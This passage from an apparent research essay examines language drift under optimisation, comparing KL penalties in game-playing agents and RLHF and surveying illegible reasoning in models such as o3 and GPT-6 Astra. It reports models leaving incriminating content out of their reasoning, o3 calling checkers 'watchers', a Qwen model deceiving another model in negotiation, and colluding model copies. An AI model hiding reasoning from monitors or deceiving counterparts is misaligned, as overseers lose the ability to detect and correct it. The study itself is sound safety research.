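| Captioner fine-tuned on the task | 82 | 62 |
| Captioner fine-tuned with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Frozen captioner plus a trained chooser | 83 | 86 |

The agents that invented their own code understood each other almost perfectly, but people reading it did no better than chance. Fine-tuning a captioner that already wrote English raised its score with the trained listener by five points but lowered its score with people by sixteen. A KL penalty toward the original captioner recovered seven of those sixteen points.

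The best speaker in the table combined a frozen captioner, which proposed 20 sentences, with a separate component trained to choose which of them to send. This selection alone made the descriptions more useful for telling the pictures apart, and people did better with them than with plain captions.

Lazaridou and colleagues then tested whether good English prevents private conventions. They replaced the captioner's sentences with captions people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true, and the speaker could only choose among them. When training adjusted only this choice, people identified the target slightly more often than the trained listener, 92% to 88%. When training also adjusted the networks both agents used to process the pictures, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which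 was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or even the brightness of the image.

The human score fell by only four points, to a still high 88%. But among the language experiments, this is the closest parallel to the Hanabi agents' colour hints. A KL penalty on wording, or a reader checking each sentence for good English, would probably miss the drift, because people wrote these sentences about the picture.

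### Re-teaching the language

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) returned to the translation game with a remedy that did not need pictures or a language-model score. It borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A copy of the current agent, called the teacher, trains on the task for 4,000 steps and then translates a batch of French sentences. The original agent, called the student, imitates those translations for only 200 steps. The student's partner then adjusts to the student, a new teacher is copied from the student, and the cycle repeats.

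Because the imitation phase lasts only 200 steps, the student easily picks up the teacher's regular patterns but tends to miss odd habits that the teacher has just developed. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

Without any constraint, the English score in this version of the game fell from 29.39 to 14.5, while the German score rose from 15.68 to 27.11. (The English loss is smaller in the paper's text, at 10.2 points, than in its results table.) With the cycle of re-teaching, the scores were 29.4 for English and 28.29 for German. A simpler method, continuing to train on the original human translations during the game, did nearly as well, with 29.73 for English and 27.35 for German.

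Twenty-two people, who did not play the game themselves, compared pairs of sentences from the different systems. When they could see the French source, they preferred the original translator, from before the game, to the unconstrained one in 75% of comparisons. They preferred the re-taught agent to the original translator in 60%, but that result could easily be chance.

Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which did worse on both languages than no constraint at all. The KL divergence from a policy P to a reference Q splits into two parts:

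$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=-H(P)-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ln Q],$$

where *H*(P), the entropy, measures how varied the policy's output is. Lowering the divergence therefore means writing what Q finds probable and also keeping the output varied. The researchers blame the pressure for variety, and removing it helped. Their reference was a language model of English captions that never saw the French, however, so it had the same blind spot as the language-model score. The reference model in RLHF does see the prompt, which makes this a poor guide to how that penalty behaves.

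More training didn't weaken the agents' tendency to drift from English. When the researchers stopped re-teaching after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary training, the English score dropped at once and the German score kept rising.

### What the small agents add to the argument

These results support the premise that a task score does not itself select human language, and the conclusion that optimisation without an anchor can leave it. They also add a condition that the four-line argument omits. Lu and colleagues ran a toy signalling game in which agents first learned the correct words for 10 objects out of 3,125, and then drifted. The number was deliberately small, because agents given more examples solved the game completely in the language they had been taught and did not drift. If the human way of doing something already earns the full score, moving away from it cannot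 increase the reward. In the translation game, the agents had learned from talks but had to translate captions, so they could raise their score substantially by changing their language.

The translation results don't show whether separate runs drift to different places. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) came closest to a cross-play test in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*. They trained 50 agents from different random seeds on a picture-guessing game, combining self-play with 10,000 captioned examples. When the agents played with one another, scores were uneven, and agents did slightly better with their own partners. This drop was much smaller than the collapse in Hanabi. Lowe and colleagues attribute the variety among agents to the number of policies that fit both the human examples and the reward, which shrinks as examples are added. In the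 signalling game, this would be like human data ruling out most of the 120 codes before self-play could choose one.

Drift also depends on whether the listener is learning. In the experiments with the clearest drift, the listener learned at the same time as the speaker, so a strange message could become useful. Lazaridou and colleagues repeated some of their training with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. People's success with the captioner fine-tuned under a KL penalty rose from 69% to 75%, and two of the three other speakers they retrained also improved. In RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it, so it resembles the fixed listener more than the adapting one. It can still have errors to exploit, but it will not adapt to a private code. A model that reads its own chain of thought may be closer to the adapting pair, because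 the same network writes and reads it.

### Large language models against copies of themselves

Large language models start with far better English than any of these agents had. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is.

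One of the games requires conversation. In every round, two players divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both simultaneously state how many coins they want. The pair earns the most if they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to the winner. Since the winner changes from round to round, both players earn more this way over time.

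In every model family, the agents ended up greedy, telling each other their hands honestly and then each demanding all the coins. Their messages kept their ordinary meaning, but what they did next changed. The penalty coefficient in this game was only 0.001, so the penalty probably did little to keep the agents using ordinary English. A simpler explanation is that they had no reason to stop using it, since a player can report a hand of scissors in plain English and would gain nothing from a private code.

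The greedy outcome also differs from a convention, because the rewards pushed all these models toward it. Pairing agents from separate runs (cross-play) would not reveal the problem, since two greedy agents would presumably each behave as the other expects.

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that stayed fixed. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano. Qwen sometimes misstated which hand beat which and proposed a split in its own favour, and GPT-5 nano accepted. This kind of trick works only if the other model understands the message. The researchers ran the experiment only once because of its cost.

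The researchers restored cooperation without a stronger human anchor by using a different training method, Advantage Alignment, which adjusts each update to account for how an agent's actions affect its opponent's incentives. In the conversation game, most of the agents trained this way learned to report their hands, give the coins to the winner and retaliate against greedy players. The researchers say these agents coped with differently worded messages in informal trials, but the measured results come from games between programs.

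A negotiation experiment had a more favourable outcome. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-14B a moral or practical dilemma to negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. The two copies had opposing priorities, such as cutting costs and raising quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had reached a concrete agreement and scored the final written solution. Training used this score to adjust the words of the negotiation itself, with the KL penalty set to zero.

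Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that the model became much better at resolving conflicts and kept its general abilities on standard tests. The two copies were rewarded only if an outside reader could recognise that they had agreed, which discouraged a private code. The result therefore doesn't show whether self-play would have preserved readable English if only the two copies had needed to understand the messages. The outside reader and the main judge in the evaluation were both language models, so it remains unclear how well the trained negotiator would work with a person.

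Groups of models can also change their behaviour with no further training. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of Qwen3-8B decide each round whether to collude. Colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if enough others joined them and by 0.8 if too few did, while those who stayed out kept what they had. The game has the structure of a stag hunt, so a group can settle on either colluding or staying out. Each copy saw everyone's past choices and results before deciding again.

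When collusion needed only four copies to succeed, 76.8% of the copies colluded at the start. Fine-tuning against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another, but the rates rose again as the copies saw collusion succeed. When collusion needed six or eight copies, early attempts failed and deterred further ones. The models' weights stayed fixed across rounds, so the group's habit existed only in the record of past rounds that each copy read.

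## The two penalties compared term by term

piKL and RLHF use the same penalty formula. When the other players in a game hold still, the two penalised problems also have the same solution. They come apart when the other players respond, because a game can then have several stable outcomes where RLHF has one.

### The two objectives

piKL-hedge is the version of piKL that Jacob and colleagues built for Diplomacy. It gives player *i* the utility

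$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here π_i is the player's policy for the turn, and π_{−i} represents the other players' policies. The term u_i is the player's expected score when all of them act, τ_i is the anchor policy that imitates people, and λ_i is the penalty coefficient.

As in Diplodocus's search, every simulated player samples an action in each of many rounds. The program then works out how each alternative would have scored against what the others sampled. Let $Q^{t-1}(a)$ be the average of those scores for action *a* over the rounds so far. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the policy for round *t* is

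$$\pi_i^t(a)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda_i\ln\tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda_i}\right\},$$

where ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The symbol κ is the temperature of hedge, the older algorithm that piKL-hedge modifies. A high temperature spreads the policy over many actions, and a low one concentrates it on the best. With λ at zero the rule is ordinary hedge. Bakhtin and colleagues lower κ roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so it approaches zero in a long search.

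The RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

In the formula, *x* is a prompt from the training set 𝒟, *y* is the model's response, r(x,y) is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model and β is the penalty coefficient. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the reward model and the reference model are fixed, so training changes only the model's policy, π. Nothing in the formula corresponds to π_{−i}, the policies of the other players.

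The divergence here is between distributions over whole responses, and it adds up token by token (a token is a word or part of one). An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token from the reference model adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. With β at 0.05 and the penalty summed over the text, this lowers the reward by half a point.

### The shared solution

Suppose the other players' policies are fixed, so that each action has a fixed value Q(a), and set κ to zero. The exponent in the piKL rule becomes Q(a)/λ + ln τ(a), and since the exponential of ln τ(a) is just τ(a),

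$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

The RLHF optimum, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives it, is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the rest of the expression over all responses. The two solutions match symbol for symbol.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains an identity that proves this is the best policy. Write *v* for the value or reward. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives v(a) = λ[ln π\*(a) − ln τ(a) + ln Z]. Putting that into the objective for any policy π, the terms in τ cancel and leave

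$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise. So π\* is the only best policy, and every nat of distance from it lowers the objective by λ.

In RLHF, nobody can compute Z because it is a sum over every possible text, so training approaches the optimum through samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the subject of the survey, rearranges the same formula so that developers can train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

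In games, the closed form holds only when κ is negligible. If κ equals λ, the rule uses the square root of the anchor, so when people choose between two equally good actions in a ratio of 99 to 1, the rule chooses between them at about 10 to 1. A short search therefore follows human proportions less closely than the closed form suggests.

### A worked example

Take three actions that people choose with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and that score 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The rarest action pays best.

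| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Anchor × exp(value/1) | 0.700 | 0.321 | 0.016 |
| Policy at coefficient 1 | 0.675 | 0.309 | 0.016 |
| Anchor × exp(value/0.1) | 0.700 | 0.788 | 1.484 |
| Policy at coefficient 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

With a penalty coefficient of 1, the policy nearly copies the anchor. With a coefficient of 0.1, it takes the third action half the time, although people take that action only 1% of the time. The second policy averages 0.276 points and is 1.67 nats from the anchor, so it scores 0.109 after the penalty. With the same coefficient, copying the anchor would score 0.034, and always taking the third action would score 0.039.

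The ratio between any two actions explains most of what the penalty can and can't do:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{\tau(a)}{\tau(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{v(a)-v(b)}{\lambda}\right).$$

If *a* and *b* score the same, the exponential is 1 and the policy keeps the anchor's ratio between them. If all three actions scored 0.5, the best policy would be the anchor itself, whether the coefficient were 1, 0.1 or a millionth. The choice among them would be arbitrary only if the coefficient were exactly zero. As at the road junction, even a tiny penalty settles such a tie in favour of the human habit, provided the values are fixed.

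If a departure raises reward, however, preventing it takes a coefficient large enough to outweigh the gain. The third action overtakes the first once the coefficient falls below 0.5/ln 70, or about 0.12, and keeping the third action under 5% takes a coefficient of about 0.28 or more. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound that depends on how rare the highest-reward option is in the reference, how far its reward exceeds the runner-up's, and β. Here the lead is 0.4, and the bound guarantees the third action at least 99% of the policy at any coefficient below about 0.043. Rarity gives surprisingly little protection, since it enters only through a logarithm. If people took that action once in a million times instead of once in a hundred, the coefficient would only have to halve for the same guarantee to hold.

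### Right and wrong answers

The equal-value case matters most for RLVR, where many texts earn the same reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the closed form multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Correct lines of reasoning that are rare in the reference therefore stay rare. *SAGE* (2026) treats this as a drawback, but it is reassuring for someone worried about legibility, because it also applies to correct reasoning that is hard to read.

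Suppose the reference model writes a garbled chain of thought 1% of the time on some problem, and its garbled attempts are right 90% of the time and its readable ones 50%. Then 1.8% of its correct responses are garbled. For any β above zero, the garbled share at the penalised optimum can't exceed that figure. Taken literally, the formula implies that rewarding only the answer would hardly affect readability on that problem.

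Trained networks may not reach that optimum, though. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the reference policy restricted to correct answers, so training must produce some other policy. Suppose one reachable policy is right 98% of the time at a distance of 1 nat from the reference, and another is right 99% of the time at 5 nats. The second scores higher whenever β is below 0.0025, because the gain of 0.01 then exceeds the penalty for 4 more nats. At small β, almost any gain in accuracy outweighs closeness to the reference. The paper's qualitative prediction is that training will drift toward policies that produce a narrow range of correct answers.

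*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to reward maximisation itself. On that account, the KL term only counteracts the pressure to settle on a few of many equally good outcomes, and developers have to tune it carefully. The closed form describes the policy that training should produce, but both papers give reasons why training may produce a different one.

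### Two players and two codes

So far every action has had a fixed value. In a coordination game, an action's value depends on the partner, which gives the penalty an effect that has no counterpart in RLHF.

Two players each choose code A or code B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. People nearly always use A, so the anchor puts 0.99 on A and 0.01 on B for both players. If the partner uses B with probability *p*, then B earns *p* on average and A earns 1 − *p*. The shared formula gives the player's best reply, and at an equilibrium both players use B with the same probability, so

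$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,\exp\left(\frac{2p-1}{\lambda}\right).$$

At λ = 0.1 this equation has three solutions. In one, both players use the human code, A, and the probability of B is about one in two million. In another, both use B with probability 0.995. The third, where the probability of B is about 0.80, is unstable. Both players move to A if they expect B less often than that, and to B if they expect it more often.

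Both players do much worse with the alien code, B, netting about 0.54 each after the penalty, compared with 0.999 with A. But neither gains by switching alone, since a player who goes back to imitating people while the partner stays with B nets about 0.01. Two agents that have already settled on B will therefore stay there when a designer adds a penalty of this size. Even agents that start without a preference can end up with B, because piKL-hedge works from sampled actions, and a few early coincidences can push its running averages far enough toward B that the agents settle there.

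At λ = 0.5, only the human code survives. A player whose partner always used B would choose B only 7% of the time, so a habit of using B can't sustain itself. In the single equilibrium, players choose B about 0.14% of the time. The alien code disappears once λ rises above roughly 0.12.

In the worked example, the two codes are equally good, so any positive penalty would settle the tie in favour of the human one if the partner had fixed habits. When the partner also adapts, the penalty has to be large enough to stop the two players from rewarding each other's departures from the human code. A weaker penalty can fail to remove even a purely arbitrary convention.

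RLHF with a fixed reward does not have this problem. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-penalised objective of this kind has a single optimal policy, which gives every action some probability if the reference does. Two runs that optimised this objective perfectly, with the same reward, reference and β, would therefore end at the same policy. The guarantee no longer holds once the reward depends on another learner. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, for example, the French-to-English agent's reward depended on a German-writing partner that was still learning.

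Bakhtin and colleagues prove that when both players use the paper's method, their policies converge to a unique equilibrium of the penalised game. This holds for the last iterate, the policy from the latest round of search, rather than for an average over rounds. But the theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games, where the players cannot both gain from a private code.

For games in general, the proven result is weaker. Each player has vanishing regret, meaning that over many rounds a player does almost as well, after the penalty, as the best single policy would have done against the same moves by the others. Both equilibria of the code game at λ = 0.1 meet this condition, because B is the best reply to a partner who keeps choosing B. The proofs therefore do not establish which convention piKL will find in Diplomacy.

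### What the matching terms stand for

The symbols match, but they stand for different things in the two settings.

| | piKL in Diplomacy | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| When the penalty applies | During search before each move, and in Diplodocus also during training | During training, which changes the model's weights |
| Choices compared | Up to 30 candidate actions per player | Every text the model could write |
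| Whose departures cost something | Every player's, including those of simulated partners | Only those of the model in training |
| What the reference is | A network that imitates human play | Usually a model that developers have already tuned |
| Where the value comes from | Expected score against the others' simulated moves | A fixed reward model |
| Coefficient | One λ per player, or a mixture in Diplodocus | One β, fixed or steered toward a target |

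When piKL searches during play, it directly applies a penalty for departing from the anchor in every position that comes up. RLHF applies its penalty only during training, on the training prompts. Once the model is in use, the penalty no longer applies, and the model's behaviour on an unfamiliar prompt depends on how the changed weights generalise.

The limit of 30 candidates restricts play separately from the penalty. An action outside the list is never played, whatever its score or the value of λ. RLHF has no such list, so any text to which the reference model gives some probability remains possible, and a high enough reward can make it common.

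How an agent models its partner may matter more than the penalty on the agent itself. Suppose an agent in the code game models its partner with a high λ, as someone who uses A 99% of the time. Code A is then worth 0.99 and B 0.01, so the agent will choose A even if its own λ is close to zero. Human behaviour influences the agent through the values of its actions, as it did in Diplodocus. In RLHF, it can do so only through a reward model trained on people's judgements.

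λ in piKL can also describe people, as with Diplodocus's player types. If the anchor treats all actions alike, piKL-hedge leads to what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, and a mistake becomes exponentially rarer the more it costs. Jacob and colleagues present their method as a generalisation that adds what is known about human habits. β does not describe people, and only sets how much reward justifies a departure from the reference.

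Developers have also set β by its effect. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, describes how the first RLHF work on language models chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t),$$

where e_t is the relative gap between the current divergence and the target, capped at 0.2 in either direction. β therefore rose or fell by at most 2% per step. Later recipes returned to a small fixed β, and many for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

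### What the reference imitates

Bakhtin and colleagues kept the human anchor fixed throughout training. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that in language-model training, the reference may be an initial fine-tuned model, some other prior, or the policy from the previous step. A model fine-tuned on example answers resembles people only as far as those examples and its earlier training do. If later training starts from a model that already writes oddly, the penalty will preserve the oddity.

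A moving reference is weaker still. Each round of optimisation multiplies the reference by exp(v/λ). If the result becomes the next reference and the values stay the same, then after *k* rounds the policy is proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,\exp\big(k\,v(a)/\lambda\big),$$

which is what a single round would give with the coefficient divided by *k*. Ten rounds at coefficient 1 would take the worked example from its near-copy of the anchor to the policy for 0.1, with half its weight on the third action. Each round would look like a small step.

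An anchor that does imitate people can fail in another way, because it is only reliable in situations its examples cover. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines policies that choose a continuous action, such as how far to move a joint, from a bell-shaped distribution. Far from the recorded demonstrations, the imitating policy's distribution could become very narrow. The KL penalty then grew very large for any action outside that narrow range, and learning became slow and unstable. Diplomacy orders and tokens are not continuous, so this failure doesn't carry over exactly, but a penalty toward an imitation of people can still be strictest where no person supplied an example.

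### The direction of KL

Both piKL-hedge and RLHF use KL(policy, anchor), which averages over what the policy does. The tree search that Jacob and colleagues used for chess and Go implicitly uses KL(anchor, policy) instead, and the two directions penalise rare behaviour quite differently.

Tree search has no explicit KL term. On each trial it follows the move with the highest

$$Q(a)+c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

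where n(a) is the number of trials already spent on the move, N is the total so far and *c* is the constant that sets the pull toward the anchor. The share of trials each move has received then serves as the policy. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, Grill and colleagues (2020) show that these shares track the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a Q(a)\,\pi(a)-\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N},$$

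with |A| the number of available moves.

Jacob and colleagues' paper prints this formula with a plus sign before the KL term and a coefficient proportional to *c*√N. The plus sign looks like a slip. KL(anchor, policy) grows without limit as the policy's probability for any move the anchor uses approaches zero, so with a plus sign the objective would reward abandoning human moves and would have no maximum. The coefficient also differs from Grill and colleagues', which shrinks roughly as *c*/√N in a long search. Using *c*√N would be right only if the value term were also multiplied by N. Jacob and colleagues describe the effect of *c* correctly, and their experiments ran ordinary tree search, so the misprint shouldn't affect their results.

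The scaling matters to anyone reusing a setting. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, a pull of 2 and 50 trials give a λ of about 0.17. With 5,000 trials, the same pull gives about 0.028, so the search holds to human play about six times less strongly. The KL reading is also only approximate in a short search. Grill and colleagues bound the gap between the shares of trials and the exact solution, assuming the solution itself does not change. For 35 moves, the bound is 0.40 after 50 trials and 0.007 after 5,000.

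With the direction reversed, the exact solution is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)},$$

where the number α makes the probabilities add up to one. Applied to the three actions of the worked example, the two directions give these policies:

| Coefficient | KL(policy, anchor) | KL(anchor, policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675, 0.309, 0.016 | 0.673, 0.308, 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.50 | 0.14, 0.07, 0.79 |
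| 0.01 | almost 0, almost 0, almost 1 | 0.014, 0.007, 0.979 |

Both penalties keep equally valued actions in the anchor's proportions, but they treat actions of unequal value differently. KL(anchor, policy) penalizes giving up something people do, so at coefficient 0.01 the first action still has a probability of 0.014, compared with about 10⁻²⁰ under the other direction. At 0.1, however, it lets the rare third action rise to 0.79, compared with 0.50 under the other direction.

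An action that people never take shows the difference most clearly. KL(policy, anchor) is infinite for any policy that uses it, so the best policy never does. KL(anchor, policy) charges nothing for the action as such, only for the human actions it displaces. If the anchor were 0.70, 0.30 and 0, the best policy at coefficient 0.1 would still give the third action more than three quarters of its weight. For keeping out behaviour that no human would produce, the direction used in RLHF is the stronger of the two. (A language model gives every text at least a minute probability, so in practice the penalty is large and not infinite.)

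*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions when training a small Qwen model on mathematics and found that the one with the policy first worked better. The paper suggests this is because the other direction kept the model's output more varied than is useful for mathematics. The comparison measured success at the task, not how close the output stayed to human writing.

Jacob and colleagues chose the direction of their KL penalty for Diplomacy because it made the theory and the programming easier, and they report that the penalty's exact form hasn't been critical for their purposes. Their report is plausible at high coefficients, where the two columns nearly agree. At lower coefficients, the same coefficient has a different effect in tree search than in piKL-hedge or RLHF, even when the values are on the same scale.

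## Testing whether language models drift, and whether the drift is arbitrary

Finding out whether language models drift requires examining the text they write. The penalty formula is not enough, because real training may miss the formula's optimum or leave the penalty out.

The comparison with self-play implies that outside readers lose the ability to follow that text, and that separate training runs depart from ordinary language in different directions, much as separately trained Hanabi agents learned different meanings for the same hint. Either claim could be true without the other. If every run developed the same shorthand, one dictionary would work for all of them, and one model could check another's reasoning. But if each run developed its own, every new model would need a new dictionary, and even a model trained in the same way would be a poor translator.

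### Fourteen models on hard science questions

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites several earlier reports of illegible reasoning. In one of them, Jose (2025) tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. Jose used the other four for comparison, including DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from.

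Jose graded how hard the chains of thought were to follow. Every reasoning model except Claude sometimes wrote illegible passages, then returned to ordinary prose for its final answer. In a chemistry problem, R1 wrote "benz Sibelius" where the name of a molecule belonged. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote such passages, which suggests that reinforcement learning was responsible. Model size explained little of the illegibility. The text became less legible later in the chain of thought, and harder questions produced more illegible passages even after Jose controlled for the length of the reasoning.

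To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut QwQ's reasoning at the first illegible passage and had another copy of the model answer using only the text before it. Wrong answers rose by 36%. The cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later, so the result shows that the later part of the chain of thought mattered, but not whether the illegible text in it did.

Jose also sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and found almost no correlation between the legibility of the reasoning and whether the answer was right (r = 0.061). If the illegible text were a better medium for reasoning than English, responses containing it should have been right more often.

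People disagree about how common such passages are. Some who have read hundreds of chains of thought from open models, including DeepSeek's, say they rarely find anything like Jose's worst examples. One suggestion was that the companies hosting the models had introduced faults, but Jose disputed this.

The Claude exception is also hard to interpret. It could mean that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage a model's English. But according to the commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Anthropic's risk report describes accidental training pressure on Claude's chain of thought. If the reward depended partly on the reasoning text, Claude's readable reasoning is weak evidence of what happens when only the answer is rewarded. Later Claude models may also have inherited the readable style by learning from the reasoning of earlier ones.

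Claude's language also has peculiarities. Sullivan and Koller describe users building "Claudish-to-English" translators. Their example of Claudish is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. People can work this out, but it takes more effort than the plain version.

### The vocabulary of OpenAI's models

In tests that OpenAI ran with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, the reasoning model o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". On GPQA questions, it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does, so the odd wording is not limited to a few hand-picked transcripts. Some of its usage is easier to decode, such as "watchers" for people who might be checking its work.

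Sullivan and Koller reproduce similar reasoning from an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, which tests AI models. It includes the fragment "Ear illusions" among other broken phrases, shortly before the model turns to its final code. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, more often switched to non-Latin scripts. Apollo found that they made up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, though the foreign words often made sense in context.

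Words such as "marinade" and "illusions" recur in o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is a reason to doubt that the models drifted independently, since three separate training runs are unlikely to arrive at the same unusual words by chance. The models may share a base model, or the later ones may have learned from o3's reasoning. Outsiders can only guess which, but either way, the three models are closer to one example of drift than to three.

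### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

A model can become harder to monitor by leaving things out of its reasoning, without its language becoming stranger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It found no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary, unrelated text. The overview does not discuss odd vocabulary.

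OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of legibility by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its raw reasoning was generally understandable but contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI expected context to explain some of these phrases but not all. The assessment covered single exchanges, but AISI had preliminary evidence that Astra may reason less legibly in the later turns of longer tasks.

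Astra can also solve longer mathematics problems without a chain of thought. In that setting, AISI estimated its time horizon, a measure of the length of problem it can solve half the time, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

Part of the unwritten reasoning may come from recurrent depth, a design in which the network processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts worry mainly about the precedent, since other companies might take the design much further. OpenAI staff quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* attribute the fall in monitorability to the model's greater intelligence, and deny that the architecture or direct training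 pressure on the chain of thought caused it. The commentary argues that the fall is too large to fit the earlier trend, and that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had earlier reported that such training reduced control. These explanations all concern which parts of its reasoning Astra writes down. Of the published findings on Astra, only the compressed style and unclear phrases bear directly on language drift.

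### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

A text can look odd and still be easy to follow, so a grader's impression of strangeness is a poor measure of legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose "transfer utility", which measures how well weaker models can finish a task when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. They evaluated 84,000 reasoning traces (chains of thought) from 12 models on three tasks. The best-performing models and the most efficient ones had the lowest transfer utility.

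Weak readers might fail because a strong model leaves out steps that it doesn't need but they do, even if every word keeps its usual meaning. Roytburg and colleagues designed the measure to capture thoroughness as well as clarity, so the ranking is stronger evidence of a growing gap between writer and reader than of language drift.

Sullivan and Koller adapted this kind of test to compare training methods. Their procedure has four steps:

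1. A trained model reads a mathematics question and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers make ten partial traces, which contain the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the reasoning.
3. A reader model receives each partial trace without the question and predicts the final answer.
4. The prediction counts as a success if it matches the answer the first model gave, even if that answer was wrong.

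The outside readers were three small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and no people took part. The readers did not see the question, because they might have solved it themselves and ignored the reasoning. An empty reasoning trace served as a control. Sullivan and Koller accept that the reader models have probably drifted too, but argue that three different models are unlikely to have drifted in the same way, so their average should roughly approximate human language.

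### Three small models, trained two ways

The writers were Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, all base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Sullivan and Koller trained each on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, once with RLVR and once with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

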